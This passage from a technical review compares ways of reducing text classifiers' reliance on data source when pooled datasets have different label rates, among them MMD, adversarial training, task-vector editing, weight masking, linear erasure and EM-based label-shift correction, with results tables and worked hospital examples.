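| | 5 | 0.066 | −0.287 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Drug abuse | 0.2 | −0.007 | 0.290 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
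| | 5 | −0.004 | −0.310 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

MMD improved the worst case in all six settings, by 0.10 on average. Ding reports a larger gain in his summary, from 0.57 to 0.76, but he compares MMD with the weaker of his two RoBERTa baselines. With a training alpha of 0.2, the MMD models' slopes were 38% to 86% smaller than the ordinary models' slopes.

When the link between source and label persists, MMD probably reduces performance. Extending the ordinary models' fitted lines back to the training alpha of 0.2 gives best-case AUPRCs of about 0.87, 0.85 and 0.98 on the three tasks. The measured values for MMD were 0.79, 0.78 and 0.96. MMD also widened the differences in AUPRC between the two sources, most clearly on hate speech with a training alpha of 5.

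Ding saw these gains even though he used the overall penalty on sources whose label rates differed by 40 percentage points. The penalty had a modest weight (λ = 0.25), and his formula compares only average representations, so the models did not have to be fully invariant. Partial invariance can reduce reliance on the source without removing all the useful information that differs between sources. The within-label penalty would be a natural next test, at least for the drug abuse notes.

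With adversarial training, AUPRC at the training alpha was between 0.33 and 0.45, which is worse than random, even though a source-dependent model should do best there. AUPRC was much higher in the worst case, so the slopes have the opposite sign from an ordinary model's. This reversal is also why adversarial training had the best worst-case scores on hate speech.

On drug abuse, the adversarial models had an AUPRC of 0.35 to 0.36 in the best case and 0.78 to 0.80 in the worst. A score that ranked every document from the source with fewer training positives above every document from the other, with random order within each source, would get 0.34 and 0.80. The models therefore apparently used little except the source, and used it in the wrong direction. This could happen if a model learned mainly the source and the sign of its scores was reversed, but the reported figures can't establish the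 cause. These results are poor evidence about how well adversarial training works when it succeeds in hiding the source.

Ding also checked whether the sources remained separable in the representation. He used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a two-dimensional map, on 500 held-out documents from each source. In both sets, 30% of the documents were positive, so a difference in label rates could not have separated them. For drug abuse, adversarial training left the sources on opposite sides of a clear line, while MMD mixed them together. The same pattern held on the other tasks, with greater separation in the less robust models.

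A t-SNE map can hide differences that exist in the full representation, as Ding acknowledges. A stricter check would freeze the trained encoder and fit a new classifier to predict the source from the encoder's output. If that classifier did much better than chance on held-out documents with equal label rates across sources, the output would still contain information about the source, even if the points overlapped on the map.

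## Can source information be removed after training?

Several methods try to repair a classifier that already relies on the source by editing the trained model. They subtract the weights that respond to the source, set those weights to zero, remove information about the source from the representation, or retrain only the final layer. All of them still need documents with a recorded source to identify what to remove.

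### Subtracting one set of weights from another

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and a task vector is the list of those changes. Ilharco and colleagues, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), treat these lists as quantities that a developer can add and subtract:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained

θ_new = θ + λτ

Here θ stands for all the model's weights and λ is a scaling factor. Adding τ to the pretrained weights with λ = 1 recovers the fine-tuned model. Adding the vectors for several tasks gives one model that can do all of them, and subtracting a vector is meant to remove an ability. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) also describes analogies, which build a vector for a new task as τ_A + (τ_B − τ_C). The edits need no further training, and *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) points out that users can finely control their strength by adjusting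 λ.

Ding's dissertation applies the idea to pooled sources. His first method is TAPER, short for task arithmetic for provenance effect reduction, and it has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the pooled documents to predict the label, and subtract the pretrained weights to get τ_label. If label rates differ between the sources, this vector also contains what the model learned about the source.
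2. Fine-tune a second copy of the pretrained model on the same documents to predict the source, and subtract the pretrained weights to get τ_source.
3. Calculate the edited weights as θ_pretrained + τ_label − λ × τ_source.

With λ = 0, the result is the ordinary fine-tuned model.

Ding tested this on RoBERTa (125 million weights) and the smallest Llama 2 (7 billion). For Llama 2 he used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a large weight matrix and learns the change to it as the product of two much thinner matrices. At rank 8, the change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is stored as about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The product is the difference from the pretrained weights, so it can serve as a task vector. The bibliography dblp also lists a journal article on this work by Ding, Sheng and colleagues, *Tailoring task arithmetic to address bias in models trained on multi-institutional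 datasets*. The results below come from the dissertation.

### Which way to subtract

In a linear model, subtracting a task vector can remove or reverse the effect of a source's header, depending on how much is subtracted. If a logistic regression starts with all its weights at zero, its task vector is its final weights. In the two-hospital example, the drug abuse classifier gives hospital B's header a weight of 2.2. Suppose a second classifier, trained to recognise B, gives the header a weight of 4. Subtracting 0.55 times the second classifier's weights brings the header's weight to zero. Subtracting the full weights brings it to −1.8, so the header counts as evidence against drug abuse.

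If the second classifier learns to recognise A instead, its weight on the header is −4. Subtracting 0.55 times that weight raises the header's weight from 2.2 to 4.4, so the edit doubles the bias it was meant to remove.

TAPER makes this mistake half the time, because it always trains the source classifier to recognise the second source. Ding's second method, DAPPER (dominance-aligned polarized provenance effect reduction), trains it to recognise whichever source has the higher positive rate in training. The two methods are identical at a training alpha of 5 and differ only at 0.2, where the first source has more positives.

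For Llama 2, TAPER did much worse than DAPPER. At a training alpha of 0.2 and λ = 1, TAPER reduced worst-case AUPRC from 0.57 to 0.41 on cognitive distortions and from 0.76 to 0.46 on hate speech, while DAPPER scored 0.63 and 0.73. The linear explanation fits RoBERTa less well, because TAPER raised RoBERTa's worst-case AUPRC by about 0.03 on every task even with the wrong direction.

RoBERTa's slopes at the same training alpha also favour DAPPER:

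| Task | Plain fine-tuning | TAPER | DAPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive distortions | −0.211 | −0.182 | −0.135 |
| Hate speech | −0.191 | −0.137 | −0.075 |
| Drug abuse | −0.049 | −0.025 | −0.019 |

TAPER's figures use λ = 1 and DAPPER's use the best λ for each task, which gives DAPPER some advantage. But on hate speech, the best λ was also 1, and DAPPER's slope was still much flatter than TAPER's.

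At a training alpha of 5, DAPPER reduced the slope on cognitive distortions from 0.156 to 0.025, but left a slope of 0.216 on hate speech. For drug abuse, Ding reports a slope of 0.004 in one place and 0.058 in another, so it is unclear how well DAPPER worked there.

### Worst-case gains and how to choose λ

Ding tried values of λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. In the table below, "best λ" is the value with the highest worst-case AUPRC on the same task, and "estimated λ" is the average of the best values on the other two tasks. For example, at a training alpha of 0.2, RoBERTa's best values were 1.0 on hate speech and 0.8 on drug abuse, so the estimate for cognitive distortions is 0.9. The best value for that task was 1.2. Random scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.50.

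| Model | Task | Training alpha | Plain | λ = 1 | Best λ | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Cognitive distortions | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| | | 5 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| | Hate speech | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | | 5 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| | Drug abuse | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| | | 5 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 | Cognitive distortions | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
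| | | 5 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| | Hate speech | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| | | 5 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| | Drug abuse | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| | | 5 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

With the best λ, the average gain is about 0.07 for RoBERTa and 0.13 for Llama 2. With λ = 1, RoBERTa gains nearly as much, but Llama 2 gets worse on average, mainly because its drug abuse classifier collapses. Llama 2 usually does best with a λ of about 0.2 or 0.4. As λ rises from zero, worst-case AUPRC and the slope both improve at first, then one improves while the other worsens, and eventually both collapse.

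A hospital could not look up the best λ in this way, because finding it requires labelled test documents in which the link between source and label has already reversed. Ding also reports performance on the same shifted tests that he used to choose it. The estimated λ is a fairer guide to what a developer could achieve, and it keeps more than 90% of the average gain for both models, but it requires other labelled, multi-source datasets on which to tune the same pretrained model.

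The three tasks also had the same training alphas and the same number of training documents, so an estimate is less certain to carry over to a hospital network with a smaller gap in label rates. Subtraction can do harm when there is no gap. At a training alpha of 1, TAPER steepened the slope on cognitive distortions from 0.042 to 0.102 for RoBERTa and from 0.003 to 0.222 for Llama 2. This suggests that λ should shrink as the sources' label rates get closer.

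### Removing the source or reversing it

Worst-case AUPRC is a risky target for choosing λ, because a model can score well on it by using the source in the wrong direction. The test reverses the training link, so a model that has learned to treat the high-rate source as negative will rank the documents correctly more often. The results for Llama 2 at the best λ look like this on two of the three tasks:

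| Task | Training alpha | Slope, plain | Slope, DAPPER | Best-case AUPRC, plain | Best-case AUPRC, DAPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive distortions | 0.2 | −0.198 | 0.152 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| | 5 | 0.214 | −0.269 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Hate speech | 0.2 | −0.095 | 0.121 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| | 5 | 0.171 | −0.175 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Drug abuse | 0.2 | −0.017 | −0.007 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| | 5 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

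On cognitive distortions and hate speech, every slope changes sign, and most become at least about as steep in the other direction. The same thing happened in the linear example when λ was too large and the header's weight went from 2.2 to −1.8. On cognitive distortions, the edited model is no better than random when the link between source and label is the same as in training. Averaged over the six settings, Llama 2's absolute slope is 0.119 before the edit and 0.121 after it.

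If no shift and a complete reversal are the only possibilities and are equally likely, the plain Llama 2 model has a higher average AUPRC than the edited one in all four settings for these two tasks, by 0.03 to 0.08. Editing improves worst-case performance, but it would benefit only a developer who was fairly confident of a reversal.

On drug abuse, both slopes become flatter and the best case barely changes, which is the desired result of an edit that removes the source. RoBERTa falls between these outcomes. At a training alpha of 0.2, its slopes keep their sign, and its best-case AUPRC on the three tasks is 0.81, 0.78 and 0.97, slightly below the plain models' extrapolated 0.87, 0.85 and 0.98.

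A developer could avoid the problem by choosing λ on many simulated shifts, as Landeiro and Culotta do for the adjustment strength v. An edited model that had reversed its bias instead of removing it would do badly on the half of the shifts that preserve the training link.

### Which words lost influence

Ding also examined which words the RoBERTa cognitive distortion model used before and after the edit. He used SHAP, a method based on game theory that gives each word or word fragment a share of the credit for a prediction. A positive value pushes the prediction towards "distorted". The models came from a training alpha of 5, where the text messages had the higher positive rate, and the edit used λ = 1. These are the average values in 500 held-out audio diary samples:

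| Word | Plain | DAPPER |
|---|---|---|
| Okay | −0.41 | −0.15 |
| Yeah | −0.40 | −0.16 |
| hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| distressed | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| stupid | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| miserable | 0.19 | 0.08 |

"Okay" and "Yeah" are typical of transcribed speech, and diaries were mostly negative in training, so the plain model could have learned to treat these words as signs of a negative. The edit greatly reduced the influence of both words. It also made the model treat the two sources more alike. Before the edit, "Okay" was the most important word in the diaries and the 20th most important in the text messages. Afterward, it ranked second in the diaries and first in the text messages.

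Ding takes this as a sign that the edited model relies more evenly on features the sources share. However, words obviously connected to distorted thinking also lost influence. "Stupid" and "miserable" each lost nearly 60% of their value, about the same proportion as "Yeah". If every word's value shrank by the same proportion, the ranking of documents would hardly change, so only differences in shrinkage could make the model more robust. "Distressed" lost about 43%, which suggests some selectivity, but the edit clearly affects more than source words.

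### Setting weights to zero

Weight masking deletes individual weights instead of subtracting a vector. In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) used it on BERT classifiers that detect dementia from transcripts. The confounder was the speaker's gender rather than the data source, but the set-up was otherwise the same. They tested each model at its worst-case alpha.

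The Extended Confounding Filter takes a trained dementia classifier and trains it further to predict gender. The first run updates only the classification layer, and each later run updates one more layer, down to the word embeddings. The method then returns to the saved dementia classifier and, in each of those layers, sets to zero the 15% of weights that changed most during the gender training.

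The Dual Filter needs only two training runs. It fine-tunes one copy of BERT to predict dementia and another to predict gender, and lists the weights that changed most in each. Sheng and colleagues then tried zeroing the weights that appear on both lists, those that appear only on the gender list, or all those on the gender list. Unlike DAPPER, the method doesn't take into account whether fine-tuning raised or lowered a weight. Zeroing a weight also removes its pretrained value, not just the change from fine-tuning.

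The transcripts came from 290 people in the Pittsburgh Corpus, who described the "Cookie Theft" picture, and from 70 people in a collection of conversational interviews. Each experiment used 480 examples for training, 120 for validation and 150 for testing, with equal numbers of men and women and of people with and without dementia. Because the corpora were small, many examples were duplicates, and the researchers acknowledge that this weakens the findings.

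In one Pittsburgh experiment, with a training alpha of 0.2, the plain model's average false positive rate differed by 0.23 between men and women. Setting 10% of the weights to zero, all chosen from those on both lists, cut the difference to 0.03 and lowered AUPRC from 0.83 to 0.80.

This is a good trade-off for fairness between men and women, but it is weaker evidence of robustness to the shift. The link between gender and dementia was reversed in the test data, so a model that stopped using gender should have ranked the transcripts better, as the edited RoBERTa did on Ding's tasks. Here the ranking got slightly worse, presumably because the deleted weights also helped to detect dementia. The 10% figure is also one point from a search over many masking ratios, and choosing a ratio raises the same difficulty as choosing λ.

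Other results point to the same overlap. Zeroing the entire gender list hurt performance more than either of the narrower choices. Masking only the classification layer, as in an earlier version of the Confounding Filter, did not remove the bias. Removing gender-related weights from the upper layers had little effect on dementia detection, but deleting even a small fraction of the word embeddings changed performance drastically.

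The masking methods did better than two methods that add bias-reducing modules to the network. At a training alpha of 3, the Extended Confounding Filter offered the best balance between AUPRC and false positive differences on the interviews, and the Dual Filter did so on the picture descriptions.

### Why removing the source can remove the label

Source and label information overlap partly because of the data used to learn what the source looks like. Suppose "heroin" appears in 60% of positive notes and 5% of negative notes at both hospitals. If half of B's training notes are positive but only 10% of A's are, the word appears in 32.5% of B's notes and 10.5% of A's. A classifier trained to recognise B can use "heroin" as a clue even though clinicians at both hospitals use the word in the same way. Subtracting that classifier's weights, or deleting the ones it relies on, makes the drug abuse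 classifier less sensitive to a word it needs.

Ding trained his source models on the same documents as his label models, with positive rates of 50% in one source and 10% in the other, so his source vectors probably contain some label information. Sheng and colleagues took the precaution of training their gender models only on healthy speakers. Similarly, the hospitals' source models could be trained only on negative notes. "Heroin" appears in 5% of those notes at both hospitals, so it wouldn't help the models identify the source. DAPPER could easily be changed to do the same. This can't prevent all the damage, since one weight in a neural network may affect both label and source predictions.

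The problem is easiest to calculate for linear erasure, which edits each document's representation (a list of numbers) instead of the model's weights. It aims to prevent any linear classifier from recovering the source. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) does this by making the average representation the same for every source while changing the numbers as little as possible. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the source, removes the direction that classifier uses from the representations, and repeats.

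Suppose a representation has only two numbers. The content number c is 1 for positive notes and 0 for negative ones, and the style number s is 1 for notes from B and 0 for notes from A. In the two-hospital training data, the averages of c and s are 0.1 and 0 at A, and 0.5 and 1 at B. A linear score, w_c × c + w_s × s, has the same average at both hospitals only if

0.4 × w_c + w_s = 0

The only remaining score is therefore c − 0.4s, or a multiple of it. A note from B now scores 0.4 lower than a note from A with the same medical content. This style penalty exactly offsets B's higher rate of drug abuse, which is the same drawback that overall invariance has. INLP could do worse. If its first round deletes s, the next classifier can still use c to predict the hospital, and deleting c as well would leave nothing.

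If the developer calculates the averages from negative notes alone, the medical number averages 0 at both hospitals, while the style number averages 0 at A and 1 at B. The condition becomes w_s = 0, so erasure removes the style number and keeps all the medical content. Averages from a sample with equal label rates at both hospitals would give the same result. The dementia study's Wisconsin transcripts would allow the first approach, which needs only healthy speakers from both corpora.

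Even careful linear erasure removes only the traces of the source that a linear classifier can detect. A final linear layer couldn't use the remaining traces, but a more flexible classifier might. The 19 methods in the toolkit by Tan and colleagues include the Dual Filter, but not LEACE or INLP.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another method, deep feature reweighting (Kirichenko et al.), keeps the encoder unchanged and fits a new final layer to data in which the source no longer predicts the label. The encoder can still represent the source, but using it would not improve the new layer's predictions on that data. In the two-number example, a layer trained on balanced notes would give all its weight to c and none to s, and the developer would not have to find or delete a source direction.

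Ding tested a closely related method, logistic regression on Sentence-BERT embeddings. He left the embedding network unchanged and trained only the final classifier on DistMatch's balanced data, which improved worst-case performance. But Sentence-BERT had not been trained on the confounded labels. An encoder already fine-tuned on them may have merged the header and the medical wording into a single number, and no final layer could then separate the two.

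The main practical limit is the amount of balanced data. BERT usually represents a text as 768 numbers, so the new layer has far fewer weights than the full network. But equal groups would leave only 80 of the two hospitals' notes to train the layer, which would need a strong penalty on its weights to avoid overfitting. The encoder also should not have been fine-tuned on those notes. If it has memorised their labels, its representation will separate the notes by label almost perfectly, and the final layer will learn little about which features work on other notes.

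## Can predictions be corrected for the new mix?

A classifier that links hospital B with drug abuse can keep using that link as evidence if someone updates its predictions when the label rates change. Invariant training and erasure, by contrast, try to remove evidence about the source. The update needs no retraining because it adjusts the probabilities that the trained model already produces.

### Correcting one note

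For this method, the model predicts the label and the source together, so with two hospitals it gives four probabilities, one for each group. If the language within each group stays fixed, Sun and colleagues correct these probabilities with

P_new(y, z | x) ∝ P(y, z | x) × P_new(y, z) / P(y, z)

The ratio is each group's share of the deployment notes divided by its share of the training notes. Dividing the four products by their total makes them sum to one. Adding the two hospitals' results for each label then gives that label's probability.

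The table shows how this applies to a note from B. The note's medical content triples the odds of a positive label, and its header identifies the hospital.

| | A, positive | A, negative | B, positive | B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training notes | 2.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Share of deployment notes | 30% | 30% | 4% | 36% |
| Ratio | 12 | 1.33 | 0.107 | 0.96 |
| Trained probability for this note | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
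| Probability × ratio | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The corrected probability of a positive label is 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25, which is the right answer for the new mix. A correction based only on the overall positive rate would lower the note's probability only from 0.75 to 0.70, because that rate falls from 40% to 34%, giving ratios of 0.85 for positives and 1.1 for negatives.

When the source is certain, the correction adds the same number to the log-odds of every note from that source, here −2.2 for B and +2.2 for A. The notes within each hospital stay in the same order, but B's notes move down relative to A's, so the correction can improve AUPRC on the pooled notes, unlike backdoor adjustment, which averages using the training P(z).

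### Estimating the new rates without labels

The deployment shares in the table are usually unknown. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate them from unlabelled data with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models when some of the data are missing. Here the missing data are the labels. For the positive rate at one hospital, the steps are:

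1. Use the training rate as the first guess.
2. Correct the probability of every new note, using the current guess as the new rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of positive and 10% of negative notes at hospital B. If 50% of B's notes are positive, as in the training data, a flagged note has an 89% chance of being positive and an unflagged one an 18% chance. If the share of positive notes drops to 10%, the classifier flags 17% of notes, and its uncorrected probabilities average 30%. EM uses that 30% as its second estimate of the share. Its next estimates are 20%, 16% and 14%, and they eventually converge to 10%.

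A confusion matrix, which lists how often each true label receives each predicted label, gives the answer in one step. If r is the new positive rate, the flagged share must satisfy

0.8 × r + 0.1 × (1 − r) = 0.17

so r is 10%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that with enough data this estimate approaches the true rate even if the classifier is biased or its probabilities are wrong. The classifier only has to respond differently to different labels. If it flagged positives and negatives equally often, the equation would have no unique solution. Lipton and his co-authors use the estimated ratios to retrain the classifier on reweighted examples, but the same ratios can also correct its outputs.

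EM uses the classifier's probabilities, which contain more information than yes-or-no flags. Saerens and his co-authors compared EM with the confusion-matrix method on artificial data, using a small neural network trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. When only 10% of the test cases were positive, EM gave an estimate of 14.7% and the confusion matrix gave 18.1%. Correcting the predictions with EM raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true rate.

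They also tried three non-text medical datasets, with positive rates of 50% in training and 20% in the test. EM raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes EM with well-calibrated probabilities as the best performer in earlier comparisons. It proposes an alternative that did better, but only on two collections of images.

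### When each note comes with its source

If the hospital network records each note's source, the correction needs only the label rates within each source:

P_new(y | x, z) ∝ P(y | x, z) × P_new(y | z) / P(y | z)

For the note from B, this gives 0.75 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.15 and 0.25 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.45, so the probability is again 0.15/(0.15 + 0.45) = 0.25. The hospitals' shares do not appear in the formula, which is why the source-aware model stayed correct when only A grew.

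*A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) proves this formula and estimates the new rates with a version of EM that fits a regression to predict the label rate from z. Here z can include several variables, such as the hospital and the patient's age. If z is only the hospital, a developer can run the four EM steps separately on each hospital's notes.

They tested the method on records of 33,166 intensive-care patients from MIMIC. The features were numeric, mostly laboratory results, and z was whether the patient was over 60. In one test, 10% of each age group in the training data had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They then sampled test patients so that the rate stayed at 10% in the younger group but rose in the older one.

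| Rate in older test patients | Balanced accuracy, uncorrected | EM on the overall rate | EM by age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Correcting by group has a small advantage under the first shift and a large one under the second, which is far more extreme than most hospitals would see. Another method designed for the same kind of shift did slightly better in some settings where the training rate was 20%.

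### When the source has to be inferred

When notes have no recorded source, Sun and colleagues use a method called test-time label shift adaptation. They run EM on all four groups at once, using the model's probabilities for each pair of label and source. A note with B's header counts towards B's two groups, and a note with no clear style counts partly towards each hospital.

A model that relies too heavily on the source during training may never learn the medical wording, and correcting its predictions afterwards cannot make up for that. Sun and colleagues therefore train the network as if all groups were equally common, a technique called logit adjustment. They then multiply the training shares back in and calibrate the resulting probabilities on labelled validation data.

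In the chest X-rays, the link was between the patient's sex and fluid around the lungs. On both the X-rays and the coloured digits, the corrected models matched the invariant ones when the link was absent and beat them when it was strong in either direction. This gives a U-shaped performance curve, so the robustness slope would miss the corrected models' advantage.

The results on text are much less encouraging. The table shows average accuracy on two text tasks and, for comparison, on a set of bird photographs. A larger change in the biggest group's share means a larger shift.

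| Data | Biggest group, training | Biggest group, test | Ordinary training | Equal subsampling | Group DRO | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI sentence pairs | 49% | 49% | 82.7% | 72.2% | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 55% | 65% | 88.0% | 79.6% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Bird photographs | 73% | 39% | 93.2% | 93.5% | 93.1% | 95.2% |

MultiNLI had no appreciable shift to correct. In CivilComments, the biggest group became even more common, which helped an ordinary model that had specialised in it. The link between source and label did not reverse in either task, so these results provide little evidence about a swap like the one between the two hospitals. They do show that correction does not always improve on ordinary training.

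Correction can also hurt rare groups, because it aims for accuracy on the actual mix. On MultiNLI, when the researchers chose models for average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 56.6% for the corrected model and 67.4% for ordinary training. The balanced model without the EM correction reached 76.3%, but the researchers chose that model for worst-group accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also removed many of the group records from the training data and filled them in with predictions. They conclude that accuracy barely drops, and on MultiNLI average accuracy fell by about one point with 94% of the records missing. But on CivilComments, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.4% and worst-group accuracy from 79.3% to 66.6%.

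*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* describes a related method that doesn't require recorded sources. It divides each label into unknown subclasses and assumes that only the shares of these subclasses change. A subclass might correspond to a source, such as a hospital, but this isn't guaranteed.

### When some new notes have labels

B's positive rate can be estimated directly from a small labelled sample. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen notes from B are positive, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 6% to 17%. The corrected probability for the example note would then lie between about 0.15 and 0.39, a wide range but far below the uncorrected 0.75.

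For the classifier that flags 80% of positives and 10% of negatives, about 320 unlabelled notes would give an equally precise estimate of B's rate. That estimate is correct only if those two percentages still hold, and a labelled sample can show whether they do. The sample has to be random, since active learning or a search for likely positives would distort the estimated rate.

With more labels, a developer can also recalibrate the model for each hospital. A common method uses the labelled notes to fit a multiplier for the model's log-odds and a constant to add to them. The constant alone can correct for a change in the label rate, while the multiplier can also correct overconfidence at that hospital.

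Recalibration matters even for models that were not trained on the task. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tests Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that gives probabilities for a list of labels supplied by the user. Such a model has no known training rate to use as the denominator of the correction, so the paper uses Jev's average prediction on unlabelled examples instead, then runs EM on test sets with simulated changes in the label rates.

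EM reduced Jev's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech. These two tasks had the largest errors without a shift, at 9.5 and 27.9 points. EM made no significant difference on the other three tasks. Recalibration with labelled examples helped much more, although the labels came from the original mix. The study did not pool sources, so it supports recalibration in general but does not test a correction by site.

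### What can mislead the estimate

EM depends on calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 89% of notes with a predicted probability of 0.89 are positive. Suppose the example classifier flagged the same notes at B but gave them a probability of 0.99 and the rest 0.01. EM would then estimate a rate of 16%, although the true rate is 10%. If the probabilities were 0.70 and 0.30 instead, EM would estimate zero. The confusion matrix method would still give 10% in both cases, since it uses only the flags.

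Iqbal and colleagues also found in a simulation that underconfident probabilities harmed EM the most, though the estimates were still much closer to the truth than with no correction. When Sun and colleagues skipped calibration on the chest X-rays, there was a large gap between EM and a correction that used the true group shares. This suggests that calibration mainly helps to estimate the shares.

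A change in language is harder to correct for because it can look like a change in the label rate. Suppose half of B's notes are still positive, but a new template makes the classifier flag 40% of negatives instead of 10%. It now flags 60% of all notes, and using the old confusion matrix gives an estimated positive rate of 71%. The correction would then raise the predicted probability for every note from B, causing more false alarms. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends EM to a type of shift that combines a changed label rate with changed features, but this also requires assumptions about how the two changes combine.

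The correction works only if every group in the new mix also appeared in training. A model trained on the dementia study's pooled transcripts would give the missing group, Wisconsin speakers with dementia, a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any ratio. The same problem affected Jev, which gave a probability of zero to the correct label in 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the task.

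The estimate also needs enough texts. Saerens and his co-authors found little loss when they cut the test set from 1,000 cases to 100, but they averaged over ten runs, which can hide large errors in individual runs. With the 80 deployment notes from hospital B, sampling error alone gives the estimated rate a margin of about 12 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 points for 1,000 notes. If there are many hospitals, some groups will be very small. Sun and colleagues suggest, in effect, adding a few imaginary notes to each group to keep its estimated share from falling to zero.

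### One note at a time, or a new hospital

EM fails on a single note because the rate that makes one note most probable is either 0% or 100%. The note whose content triples the odds would therefore get a probability of 1. A system that must classify notes as they arrive can instead use a rate estimated from recent ones. Lipton and colleagues point out that a longer window of past notes reduces sampling error but makes the estimate less current.

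Other methods of test-time adaptation change the model's weights as new data arrive, for example to make its predictions more confident. Most of this work is on images. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that existing methods of this kind perform worse when label rates change, so they are not a safe substitute for correcting predictions for the new rates.

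A new hospital C has no training shares to put in the formula. If the notes' sources are not recorded and C's notes look like B's, EM will treat the two hospitals as one. With 80 notes from each, and positive rates of 10% at B and 50% at C, it would estimate a combined positive rate of 30%. The example note would then get a probability of 0.56, but the correct probability is 0.25 at B and 0.75 at C.

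If the system records that a note came from C, a developer can use a source-blind model and estimate the rate of positive notes at C from C's own notes. This assumes that positive and negative notes at C resemble the pooled training notes with the same label. Confirming this requires labelling some of C's notes.

### Monitoring by site

A hospital network can track how many notes each site sends and what share of them the classifier flags. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1% of patients for several months and then 5% in January. If the language used for each label stays the same and the classifier can distinguish the labels, the flagged share changes only when the true rate does.

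The figures have to be separate for each site. With the example classifier applied to both hospitals, the flagged share rises from 17% to 45% at A and falls from 45% to 17% at B. The overall share falls only from 38% to 34%.

Even separate figures for each hospital can miss the shift if the classifier relies heavily on the source. A classifier that flags every note with B's header and no others will flag 100% of B's notes and none of A's, however the label rates change. A confusion matrix for either hospital would not help estimate those rates. Monitoring therefore works best with classifiers that can distinguish positive from negative notes within each hospital.

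A statistical test can help separate a real change from chance. The test used by Saerens and his co-authors compares how probable the new data are under the old rates and under the estimated ones. On their artificial data, it detected a change in every shifted test set and in none of the unshifted ones. Correcting the unshifted sets reduced accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%, so both they and Lipton and colleagues recommend correcting only after a test finds a change. Testing 20 hospitals every week at the 1% level would still produce about ten false alarms a year.

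A new template can also change the flagged share, so an alarm does not identify the cause. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the training examples to match the estimated label rates, then comparing their features with those of the new data, for instance with MMD. A large remaining difference suggests that the language has changed too and that correcting for label rates alone is not enough.

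A change in annotation rules cannot be detected from unlabelled text, so a network of sites that relies on automatic correction still needs to label a random sample from each site occasionally.

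## Which methods do best, and do larger models still need them?

Two studies compare several kinds of method on the same pooled data. Ding compares backdoor adjustment, rebalancing, invariant training and weight editing on his three tasks in the summary chapter of his dissertation. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with 18 training methods, most of them forms of rebalancing or invariant training. Neither comparison includes methods that correct predictions for the new mix.

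### Ding's three tasks

The table shows Ding's results averaged over drug abuse, hate speech and cognitive distortions, and over training alphas of 0.2 and 5. The last column is the best case minus the worst.

| Classifier | Method | Absolute slope | Worst-case AUPRC | Best-case AUPRC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | None | 0.112 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| | Backdoor adjustment | 0.032 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
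| | DistMatch, resampling | 0.053 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression on Sentence-BERT | None | 0.108 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| | Backdoor adjustment | 0.080 | 0.82 | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| | DistMatch, resampling | 0.048 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa | None | 0.168 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| | DistMatch, mixup | 0.080 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| | MMD | 0.054 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
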